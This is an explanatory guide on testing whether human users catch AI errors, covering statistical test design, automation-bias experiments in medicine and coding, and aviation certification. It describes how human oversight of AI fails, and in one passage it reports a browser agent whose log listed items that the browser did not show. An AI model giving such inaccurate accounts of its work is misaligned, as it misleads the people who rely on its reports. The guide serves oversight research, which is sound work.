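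The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Wixted describes a standard correction that replaces a perfect score in N trials with (N − 0.5)/N, so 25 catches out of 25 become 98%. The corrected rate is acceptable for estimating d′, but the pass decision should use the actual count. The formulas also assume two equally wide bell curves, which is often wrong in real data. For both reasons, testers should base the pass decision on the two rates and use d′ and c to find out what to change.

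### Choosing a remedy

Consider two invented teams, each of which fails one of the shop's two requirements:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (minimum 90%) | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong override rate (maximum 2%) | 5% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.93 | 3.72 |
| Criterion c | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| Predicted catch rate at a wrong override rate of 2% | 81% | 95% |

The last row shows what would happen if each team kept its sensitivity but moved its criterion until it wrongly held exactly 2% of correctly cleared parts. Team A would then catch only 81% of the errors. Telling the team to hold more or fewer parts would not let it meet both requirements, because a catch rate of 90% with a wrong override rate of 2% requires a d′ of at least 3.34.

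A low d′ means users can't tell wrong outputs from right ones well enough. They need better evidence or more skill in reading it, which could come from sharper images, more time per image or practice with faint cracks. Gaube and colleagues note that people monitor less well when the cues they need are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, so the shop should check the display before blaming the inspectors.

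Team B can tell the difference but holds a part only when it is nearly certain. The shop should find out why its inspectors are reluctant. Perhaps a supervisor complains about every delay, or a hold takes ten minutes of paperwork. According to Gaube and colleagues, how people interpret what they see is affected by how serious they think the consequences of errors and interventions are. The shop could shorten the paperwork and tell inspectors to hold a part whenever they are in doubt.

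*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and on the benefit or harm of each outcome, so a c of zero is not a goal in itself. When a missed crack can bring down an aircraft and a needless hold wastes an hour, inspectors should hold parts on weaker evidence than they would if both mistakes were equally serious.

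The same calculation can explain why performance changes during a shift. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses signal detection theory to study the decline in performance over a long watch. Suppose inspectors' catch rate drops from 92% to 80% by the end of the night. If their wrong override rate also drops, from 2% to about 0.4%, their sensitivity hasn't changed and they have become more reluctant to hold parts. If the wrong override rate stays at 2%, d′ has fallen from 3.46 to 2.90, which means they have become worse at seeing the damage. Shorter shifts or more breaks would then be sensible to try.

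### How many wrong outputs a test needs

Suppose inspectors catch nine of the ten wrong clearances in a test. This is weak evidence that they would catch 90% in the long run, because inspectors whose true catch rate is 80% would do at least this well in 38% of such tests.

As in a nuclear validation, the testers should presume that performance is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. They calculate the probability that inspectors with a true catch rate of exactly 90% would do at least as well as the observed result by luck. Inspectors with a lower true rate would be even less likely to do so. If the calculated probability is 5% or less, the test supports a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

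If each trial is independent and has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of no misses in n trials is:

P(no misses) = 0.9ⁿ

This is 5.2% for 28 trials and 4.7% for 29, so the smallest test that can verify the requirement has 29 wrong clearances and allows no misses.

One miss can happen in any of the n trials, so a test that allows one has to include all n possibilities:

P(at most one miss) = 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

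For 46 trials this is 0.8% + 4.0%, or 4.8%, while 45 trials would give 5.2%. To allow two misses, the testers add a third term, n(n − 1)/2 × 0.1² × 0.9ⁿ⁻², and need 61 trials.

The smallest test is the cheapest, but good inspectors often fail it:

| Wrong clearances in the test | Most misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true catch rate is 95% | Chance of passing if it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
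| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% | Over 99% |

Inspectors whose true catch rate is 95%, comfortably above the requirement, would fail the 29-trial test about three times out of four. The shop should first estimate its inspectors' catch rate from a pilot, then choose a test they would probably pass. If the pilot suggests a rate near 90%, no affordable test will help, and the money is better spent on improving the interface or the training.

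*Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an explainer from the standards organisation ASTM, describes how the aerospace industry uses the 29-trial test to qualify individual inspectors who look for cracks. The trials must be independent, and the defects must be of the same type and size, because the chance of finding a defect depends on both. Testers therefore can't make up for a shortage of cracks by counting 20 catches of obvious corrosion.

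Reversing the calculation gives the highest catch rate that a result supports with 95% confidence. If users catch the error in all n trials, that rate is the nth root of 0.05. For 15 trials, it is about 82%, so a usability validation with 15 users can't verify a 90% requirement even if every user catches the error. Although 28 catches in 29 trials is an observed rate of 97%, it supports only about 85%, so it can't verify the requirement either.

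Stricter targets need far more trials. The number of trials users must complete without a miss is roughly 3 divided by the tolerated miss rate, so the 98% target for cracks takes about 150 trials (exactly 149), and a 99.9% target would take about 3,000.

The limit on wrong overrides works the same way. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 2%, the testers need users to clear 149 correct outputs without a single wrong hold, or more outputs if the test allows some wrong holds. This rarely requires extra trials, since a realistic test contains many more correct outputs than wrong ones.

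### Several trials by the same user

All these numbers hold only if trials are independent, but two trials by the same inspector are not. An inspector who doesn't know what a hairline crack looks like will probably miss the second one as well as the first. So 60 trials by 15 inspectors provide less information than 60 trials by 60 inspectors.

Statisticians approximate this loss with the design effect:

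design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wrong outputs per user, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one user's results are to each other. It makes no difference who does the trial if ρ is 0, while each user catches either everything or nothing if ρ is 1. With an average catch rate of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, users' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

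Suppose 15 users each encounter four wrong outputs, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, so the 60 trials count as about 46 (60 ÷ 1.3). With five users and 12 wrong outputs each, the design effect is 2.1 and the 60 trials count as fewer than 29, so even a perfect score would fall just short of verifying the requirement.

Recruiting more users therefore helps more than giving each user more errors:

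| Users × wrong outputs each | Trials | Effective trials (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 69 |
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 143 |

The effective number of trials can't exceed the number of users divided by ρ, however many errors each user sees. If ρ is 0.1, ten inspectors can never count as more than 100 trials, so they could not verify the 98% target for cracks no matter how long the test ran.

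The design effect is an approximation, and a rough one when there are few users or when the catch rate is close to 100%. Testers also have to estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier test. If nobody in the pilot missed anything, testers can't tell from the data how much users differ, so they can't conclude that ρ is zero.

Images cause the same problem. If 15 inspectors all read the same four images, the testers have learned a lot about those four and very little about other damage. A mixed model is the fuller method because it can allow for both users and images. In a simple version:

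log-odds of a catch = average level + effect of this user + effect of this image

A mixed model estimates how much results vary across users and images, and uses this to estimate the uncertainty of the average. Benk and Miller used mixed models because each of their participants completed 20 trials. A team without a statistician can use the design effect to plan a test, but it should pay for a mixed-model analysis if the safety case depends on the result.

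### Setting the pass rule

Testers should write down and date the pass rule before anyone sees a result. The rule should list the scoring rules, the minimum and maximum rates, the confidence level, the number of users and trials, the groups that must pass separately, and the reasons for which a trial can be discarded. Otherwise, testers disappointed by a result could decide afterward that two missed cracks were too faint to count, raising the catch rate from 88% to 91%.

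The test should show with 95% confidence that the criteria are met. An observed catch rate of 91% in 60 trials is above the minimum, but inspectors whose true rate is 85% could easily produce it.

The system has to pass separately for each kind of error that has its own target, and it should also pass separately for each user group that the safety assessment relies on, such as the night shift. Requiring a pass for every group makes a good system fail more often, though it doesn't make it easier for a bad one to pass. If each of two groups has an 80% chance of passing, both will pass only about 64% of the time. The testers should therefore set separate criteria only for the groups that matter for safety, and report the other groups' results without a pass mark.

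A group's average can also be high even when one user performs poorly. Suppose ten inspectors each encounter 20 wrong clearances, and nine catch all of them while one catches only ten. The average is 95%, but if the inspectors share the work equally, a tenth of the parts go to someone who misses half of the AI's errors. To account for this problem, NASA chooses its standard flaw sizes for inspection conservatively, so that most trained and certified inspectors, not just the average one, should reach 90% detection with 95% confidence.

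The shop can set a minimum score for each person, but 20 trials are too few to judge anyone fairly. An inspector whose true catch rate is 90% will catch 15 or fewer out of 20 in about 4% of tests. Among ten such inspectors, there is a 36% chance that at least one scores that low by chance. It seems sensible to treat a low individual score as a reason to investigate and retest that person's skills, and to fail the whole test only if the score is far too low to be luck, as 10 out of 20 would be.

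The rule against repeating the test until the inspectors pass is the hardest to keep. Inspectors with a true catch rate of exactly 90% have a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-trial test. If the shop lets them try five times and reports only the best attempt, the chance rises to 21%.

Adding trials after a bad result has a similar effect. In the procedure that ASTM describes, an inspector who misses one of the 29 defects may be given 17 more. If she finds all of those, she passes with 45 out of 46. This is much better than starting again, because the miss still counts. But an inspector with a true detection rate of 90% can now pass at either stage, so her total chance of passing is 7.2%, above the intended 5%. Testers who want to allow one miss should plan 46 trials from the start.

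Stopping a test early because the results are bad can't produce a false pass, so a shop with a demanding target can test in rounds and stop once there are too many misses.

After a failure, the shop should keep the result and find out which step went wrong. It can test again once it has changed something that could plausibly improve performance, such as the display, the training or the workload. The new test needs different images and, where possible, different inspectors. The report to the assessor should include every attempt.

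### An example result

In a hypothetical test, 20 inspectors, ten from each shift, each review 190 images of parts that an AI system has cleared. The system was wrong to clear five corroded parts and five cracked ones, and right to clear the other 180. The shop requires a catch rate of at least 90% for corrosion and 98% for cracks, and a wrong override rate of at most 2%, all with 95% confidence. The 100 crack trials are too few to verify a 98% catch rate, so the shop has planned a second round with more cracks, which it will run only if inspectors miss no cracks in the first. A pilot suggested a ρ of 0.1 for catches and 0.01 for wrong overrides.

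| | Day shift | Night shift | Total | Supported with 95% confidence | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded parts caught | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 98% | At least 92% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Cracked parts caught | 48 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 90% | At least 82% | At least 98% | Fail |
| Correctly cleared parts held | 20 of 1,800 | 16 of 1,800 | 1% | At most 1.6% | At most 2% | Pass |

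The supported rates allow for the design effect, which matters even for the wrong holds. Their ρ is tiny, but each inspector contributes 180 trials, so the 3,600 correct clearances are equivalent to only about 1,290 independent trials.

Overall, the inspectors caught 94% of the wrong clearances, but they did worse on cracks. Ten cracks got through, eight of them on the night shift, where one inspector missed four of her five. Leaving her out would raise the catch rate for cracks to only 94%, and the shop can't leave her out while she is still inspecting parts.

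In the interviews, inspectors said they had not noticed seven of the ten missed cracks. Signal detection theory also suggests that they have trouble seeing the cracks. With a catch rate of 90% and a wrong override rate of 1%, d′ is about 3.6. At that d′, if inspectors held more parts until wrong overrides reached the 2% limit, they would still catch only about 94% of the cracks, so telling them to be more cautious won't be enough.

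The system fails, so the shop cancels the second round. The shop can use the 90% catch rate for corrosion in its safety assessment, but it can't claim 98% for cracks. It should make cracks easier to see, find out why the night shift does worse, and retrain the inspector who missed four. Until the system passes a new test, every part that the AI clears needs another independent check for cracks before it goes back on an aircraft.

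## What experiments have found about users catching AI errors

The inspectors in the invented X-ray test caught 94% of the AI's wrong clearances. In published experiments, users have usually caught a far smaller share of the AI's errors, and that share has varied widely from task to task.

### Earlier results: mammograms and a meta-analysis

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a well-known experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while the screen showed a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

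Radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These rates don't show how many cancers a clinic would miss. The categories form a scale of suspicion, so a reader who accepts a category that is one step off may still send the patient for the right follow-up. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the readers would have done with no suggestion. The AI was also wrong 30% of the time, and few hospitals would buy a system with that error rate.

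Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports its finding that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two reduced performance in decision tasks but improved it in creative ones. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI was not.

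The benchmark is the accuracy of the person or the AI working alone, whichever is better, so it rises when the AI improves. A team can therefore become more accurate while falling further behind the benchmark. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow. For a tester, the bigger limitation is that overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people caught. Several later experiments let us calculate or estimate that number.

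### Clinicians reading knee scans

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. They read every scan twice, 14 days apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The mammogram experiment has the same figure by coincidence, but there it measures something else.

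The AI was a real system making its own errors, and it was wrong on about 9% of the scans. The study's counts give these results:

| | AI right (about 182 scans) | AI wrong (about 18 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right without the AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians right with the AI | 99% | 67% |

The clinicians therefore caught about two thirds of the AI's errors and changed fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, while the AI alone was right about 91% of the time. On this task, people and AI together did better than either alone, unlike the average result in the meta-analysis.

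The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' mistakes, not a miss rate. With the AI, the clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it. But people also change their minds between two readings for other reasons. In about 64 readings, clinicians who had been wrong without the AI gave the right answer even though the AI was wrong. On balance, the AI's errors therefore led to about 70 fewer correct diagnoses, equal to roughly a quarter of all mistakes.

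This study comes fairly close to a verification test. It used real AI errors at a plausible rate, measured both kinds of mistake and included a comparison without the AI. But the clinicians were looking for a single injury, with no patient waiting, and spent about nine seconds per scan when they had the AI's diagnosis. All 40 clinicians also read the same wrong diagnoses, so the more than 700 trials with a wrong diagnosis cover only about 18 different errors.

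### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the original recommendations, while the other got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

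Reviewers scored the physicians' answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received advice with errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, three of which contained no error. If the second group did as well as the first on its three error-free cases, its first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 62% (2 × 76.1% − 90.5%). Even this probably overstates how often physicians caught the errors they read, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the rest did as well as the first group, those who consulted ChatGPT were right on only about half of the altered cases.

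The trial is a weak test of whether physicians catch AI errors. Each physician saw only three, and the trial scored diagnostic reasoning rather than how often physicians caught the errors. It also had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller gap among clinicians who used an AI tool to help diagnose autism. They were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The task was hard even with correct advice, so many of the misses that followed wrong advice could have happened without the AI.

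### Programmers checking a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles a seeded-error test. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

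Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 tasks had no usable result.) The researchers recorded how far each participant got:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
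| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected the other two defects without such targeted checks.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could catch this error by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, because the balance should be zero and the code would return a different number. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it, even though that sounds like a careful test.

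Almost every participant checked something, so a log of user activity would have looked reassuring. About half the defects got through because nobody produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Once participants had that evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases and fixed it in 26 of those 30. An editing tool that made corrections easier would therefore have helped very little.

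Dissanayake and colleagues also found that some participants accepted the code because the checks had passed, a shortcut that professional developers also described to Dhanorkar and colleagues. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if a lot depended on the result, so the 39% could be too low for serious work. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and people usually catch a larger share of errors when errors are frequent, so the 39% could also be too high for work where errors are rarer.

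### How close these experiments come to verification

| Task | Wrong outputs | Users right when the AI was wrong | Main gap as a verification test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 12 of 40, after ten correct ones | 20% to 46%, depending on experience | Simulated AI with a very high error rate |
| Knee scans | About 18 of 200 | 67% (77% without the AI) | One injury, and the same few errors for everyone |
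| Written medical cases | 3 of 6 | About 62%, by the estimate above | Three errors per physician and no direct catch rate |
| Python tasks | 2 of 6 with silent defects | 39% | Short tasks with little at stake |

None of these results meets the X-ray shop's 90% requirement. Inspectors might still meet it, because researchers often choose errors plausible enough to fool people. But a developer who claims 90% without a test is claiming a better result than any in the table.

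### Expertise

More skilled users catch more errors. In the coding experiment, beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In the knee study, the AI misled specialists on an average of 1.6 scans each, compared with 4.5 for clinicians without training in sports medicine.

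Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the wrong rating in more than half the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Skill in using AI also differs from skill in the task, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between participants' experience with AI agents and the share of defects they corrected.

The users who catch the fewest errors often gain the most from the AI. In the knee study, clinicians without the specialist training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the specialists improved only from 96.5% to 98.2%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. A developer may therefore want to sell a system to novices, whom it helps most, but base the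 safety claim on tests with experts. Testers should measure the catch rate for the least experienced group that will use the system.

### Explanations

The evidence that users spot errors more easily when an AI explains its output is mostly disappointing. Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians nine written cases, some with predictions from a systematically biased AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 clinicians in 13 US states took part. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm the biased predictions did to clinicians' accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

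Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offer a possible reason in their work on an AI agent that operates a web browser. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process was reasonable. Among three kinds of summary of the agent's work, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a comparison of the answer and the task's requirements. A process can look reasonable and still contain a bad step. In an earlier trial, for example, one participant ended up with the wrong food order because they believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart when the browser showed only two.

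The full interface that the researchers built on the better summary did not meaningfully improve accuracy, but with 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. Explanations may still help in some cases, but a developer shouldn't claim a higher catch rate just because the system has them.

When testers seed an error, they must also include the explanation that the AI would give for that wrong output. If they change the output to "cleared" but leave an explanation that describes a crack, inspectors will catch the contradiction instead of the damage.

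### Confidence displays and withheld outputs

According to TechTarget, the mammogram researchers suggested showing users how confident the AI is in each output. The interface in the knee study already showed clinicians a confidence level and a matching colour, and the researchers told them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. Yet in the lowest confidence range (25%), clinicians did worse with the AI than without it.

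A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a better result. In it, 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic light. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

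The two results are compatible. Everyone in the knee study saw the confidence display when using the AI, so the study shows that the display wasn't enough but can't rule out that it had some effect. The traffic light also used new information. An AI's own confidence often fails to reveal its mistakes, but another model may detect them.

But the traffic-light trial may have made the cue look better than it is, because researchers had planted the errors. There is no particular reason to expect three other models to agree with an error that a person inserted. They may well agree with ChatGPT's own errors, because language models learn from similar data and can fail on the same cases. The light would then be green for the errors that users most need to catch. Tests of such a display should use the AI's natural errors and report the catch rate separately for errors with a green light.

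Another option is to withhold the outputs most likely to mislead. The knee researchers found a range of AI scores in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and 16 of the 200 scans had scores in that range. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on these scans would reduce misled readings from 132 to 77 and lose only 27 of 833 corrections. However, total mistakes would fall only from 290 to 265. The estimate is also optimistic, because the researchers chose and evaluated the range on the same readings, and nobody read the scans under the new rule. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studies the same approach for patient groups for whom an AI is less accurate.

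Withholding outputs changes which errors the catch rate covers. If the X-ray system stops giving results for its doubtful images, inspectors check those images manually, and the remaining AI errors are ones made with high confidence. As with a retrained AI, inspectors may catch a smaller share of those errors, so the shop would need to test again.

### Committing to an answer first

Some interfaces make users think about a problem before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. The aim is to get a judgement from the user that the AI hasn't influenced, and to make any disagreement with the AI visible.

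The knee study gives a rough idea of what this could achieve, because every clinician also read every scan without the AI. On the scans the AI got wrong, their unaided answers were right 77% of the time. If they had committed to those answers first, the software could have pointed out the conflict and asked them to look again. That makes 77% an approximate upper limit on the share of AI errors they could catch through their own first reading, only ten percentage points above the 67% they caught with the AI on the screen from the start.

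This design would also create extra work and false alarms. The clinicians had the wrong answer on about 12% of the scans where the AI was right, and each of these would also raise a conflict. If the AI was right on 182 scans and wrong on 18, a clinician would face about 21 conflicts where the AI was right and 14 where it was wrong. Users who learn that the AI is usually right in these disagreements may start giving in to it, which would lower the catch rate again. The calculation doesn't show how often this would happen, so a team that plans to use this design should test the complete procedure and score the final answer rather than the first, since only the final answer affects the patient or the part.

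### Warnings, training and practice on known errors

Clinicians in the knee study saw examples of correct and wrong AI diagnoses before they started. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Both groups still accepted many errors, so such training isn't sufficient. It may have helped, but neither experiment had a comparison group without the training to test this.

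Feedback on a person's own mistakes looks more promising. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects that participants corrected then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of the tasks with silent defects in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%.

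Part of this improvement probably came from practice with the interface, and part from suspicion. One participant said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure of 28% is therefore the better estimate for daily work.

The effect of seeing the AI fail may also fade quickly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. If further studies confirm it, practice on known errors would have to continue during normal work after the training course ends.

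Research on such practice is still early. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that combined a lecture on the limits of AI with a custom-built chatbot. It notes that there is little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training.

### Users don't know which errors they miss

In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence in the finished code from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left a silent defect in place. The feedback after the first round had no significant effect on their confidence, even though they then caught more defects. In interviews after the knee study, 20 clinicians said the AI had not misled them at all.

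Users' statements about their checking habits are also weak evidence that they catch errors. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of the 16 participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand. They may well do so, but the programmers who missed defects had also checked their code.

In the coding experiment, participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked each solution gave some indication of whether they had caught the defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 when they caught it and 3.49 when they missed it. They were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally gave high ratings were not more thorough than others. Time was a clearer sign, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they corrected and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Testers can use such differences to investigate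 misses, but a long review doesn't prove that the user caught the defect.

### Where users do well

Some errors are much easier to catch. In the coding experiment, participants corrected 75% of the defects in the billing task and readily identified defects that made the automatic checks fail. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians rejected a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in three quarters of the cases, but 10% of cases still led to unnecessary treatment.

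In these tasks, users had a practical way to check the output. A programmer can test a refund in a minute, and a clinician can look at the heart trace. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently. This suggests spending money on better evidence, such as a sharper image or a direct link to the source document, before warnings.

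*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two kinds of notes apart, and the researchers concluded that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. The trial planted no errors, so it can't show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

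### What a tester should assume at the start

Before testing, it is reasonable to plan for users to miss a third to two thirds of the AI's plausible errors. At the knee study's catch rate of 67%, the X-ray shop would release 0.66% of damaged parts after a wrong clearance, more than three times the 0.2% it tolerates. These figures are useful for budgeting design work and testing, but they are not evidence for the safety assessment.

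A small pilot can show whether the plan is realistic. If ten inspectors each encounter one wrong clearance, they will catch nine or more in only about 11% of such pilots if their true catch rate is 67%, compared with 91% if it is 95%. Catching only six would therefore be a good reason to improve the display before running 200 trials.

The tester should also expect the catch rate to depend heavily on which errors are in the test. In the coding experiment, participants corrected 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task called Conflicts. The agent, the interface and the pool of participants were the same, and the difference had not shown up in the researchers' pilot. A team that seeded only the billing defect would have reported a catch rate almost twice the true average. Since the rate varied this much between short Python tasks, a rate measured on mammograms should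 not be assumed to apply to aircraft parts.

Even within medicine, findings from one task may not apply to another. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, points out that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. Its warnings therefore rest on studies of mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue samples. A sonographer can move the probe and look again from another angle, which a radiologist with a finished image cannot do, but she also has to judge the suggestion during the scan. Being able to look again could help sonographers catch more errors, and having to judge during the scan could make them catch fewer. Only a test with sonographers would show which matters more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise notes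 that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis used written cases or structured tasks, while doctors in a consultation are still gathering information when the advice arrives.

Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence. This is a good reason to expect that people in a cockpit or a maintenance shop will also miss AI errors. But the catch rates of radiologists and programmers can't be used to estimate a pilot's, because a pilot has other instruments, a second crew member and sometimes only seconds to act.

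## How the test fits into aviation certification

A developer who has tested whether pilots catch an AI system's errors needs to know where the result belongs in the certification evidence. Aviation has no single standard for overseeing AI. Different documents cover the system, its software and its users, so a claim that the crew will notice an error can be accepted under all of them without anyone testing it.

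Developers already make such claims. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* quotes Kairós Aeroespacial on its cockpit system, which helps crews compare options: "The pilot remains the decision-maker". In an invented example, a similar assistant proposes another airport when the destination closes, and the crew accepts or rejects it. The dangerous error is proposing an airport whose runway is too short for the aircraft.

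### How the crew gets the task

ARP4754B, called ED-79B in Europe, is the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems. Developers list what the system is supposed to do, work out how each function could fail, and classify each failure by severity. The severity determines the highest failure rate allowed and the development assurance level, which is how rigorous the development work has to be:

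| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much higher workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
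| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

An assurance level describes how thoroughly software was checked, not how often it fails. Developers of Level A software have done more reviews and tests than Level D requires, and independent people have checked more of that work. Nobody has run Level A software for billions of hours to measure how often it fails.

Developers then allocate each task to hardware, software or people. In the example, the software displays the runway length and the landing distance the aircraft needs, and the crew rejects the proposal if the runway is too short. From then on, the safety assessment contains an assumption about the crew, which can change the severity of the AI's error:

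| Assumption | Effect of a proposed runway that is too short | Severity | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew always rejects the proposal | A little extra work | Minor | D |
| The crew may accept the proposal | The aircraft may run off the end of the runway | Hazardous or catastrophic | B or A |

A single assumption about the crew can therefore lower the assurance level by two or three steps. Under ARP4754B, developers should validate their assumptions, and an oversight test is the most direct way to validate this one.

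AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes, lets developers count on the crew to deal with a failure. (AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", a method the authority accepts for satisfying a rule.) The developer has to consider what information the crew gets and how complex the necessary action is, and the action must not require exceptional skill. These conditions work well for a failure that the aircraft announces, such as an engine fire with a warning light and a checklist. No warning appears when an AI system suggests a plausible but wrong airport, so the developer first has to show that crews notice the error.

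### What software testing covers

Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard (ED-12C in Europe), testers run requirements-based tests with normal inputs and with abnormal ones, such as a missing runway length. They also check how much of the code the tests execute. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision in the code, and at Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard has 26 objectives at Level D and 71 at Level A.

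None of the 71 objectives in DO-178C requires a pilot. A DO-178C test can show that the display gives the right runway length, but the requirement that the crew reject a short runway is not among the software requirements, because it was allocated to people under ARP4754B. A higher assurance level would make the display more trustworthy but provide no more evidence about the crew.

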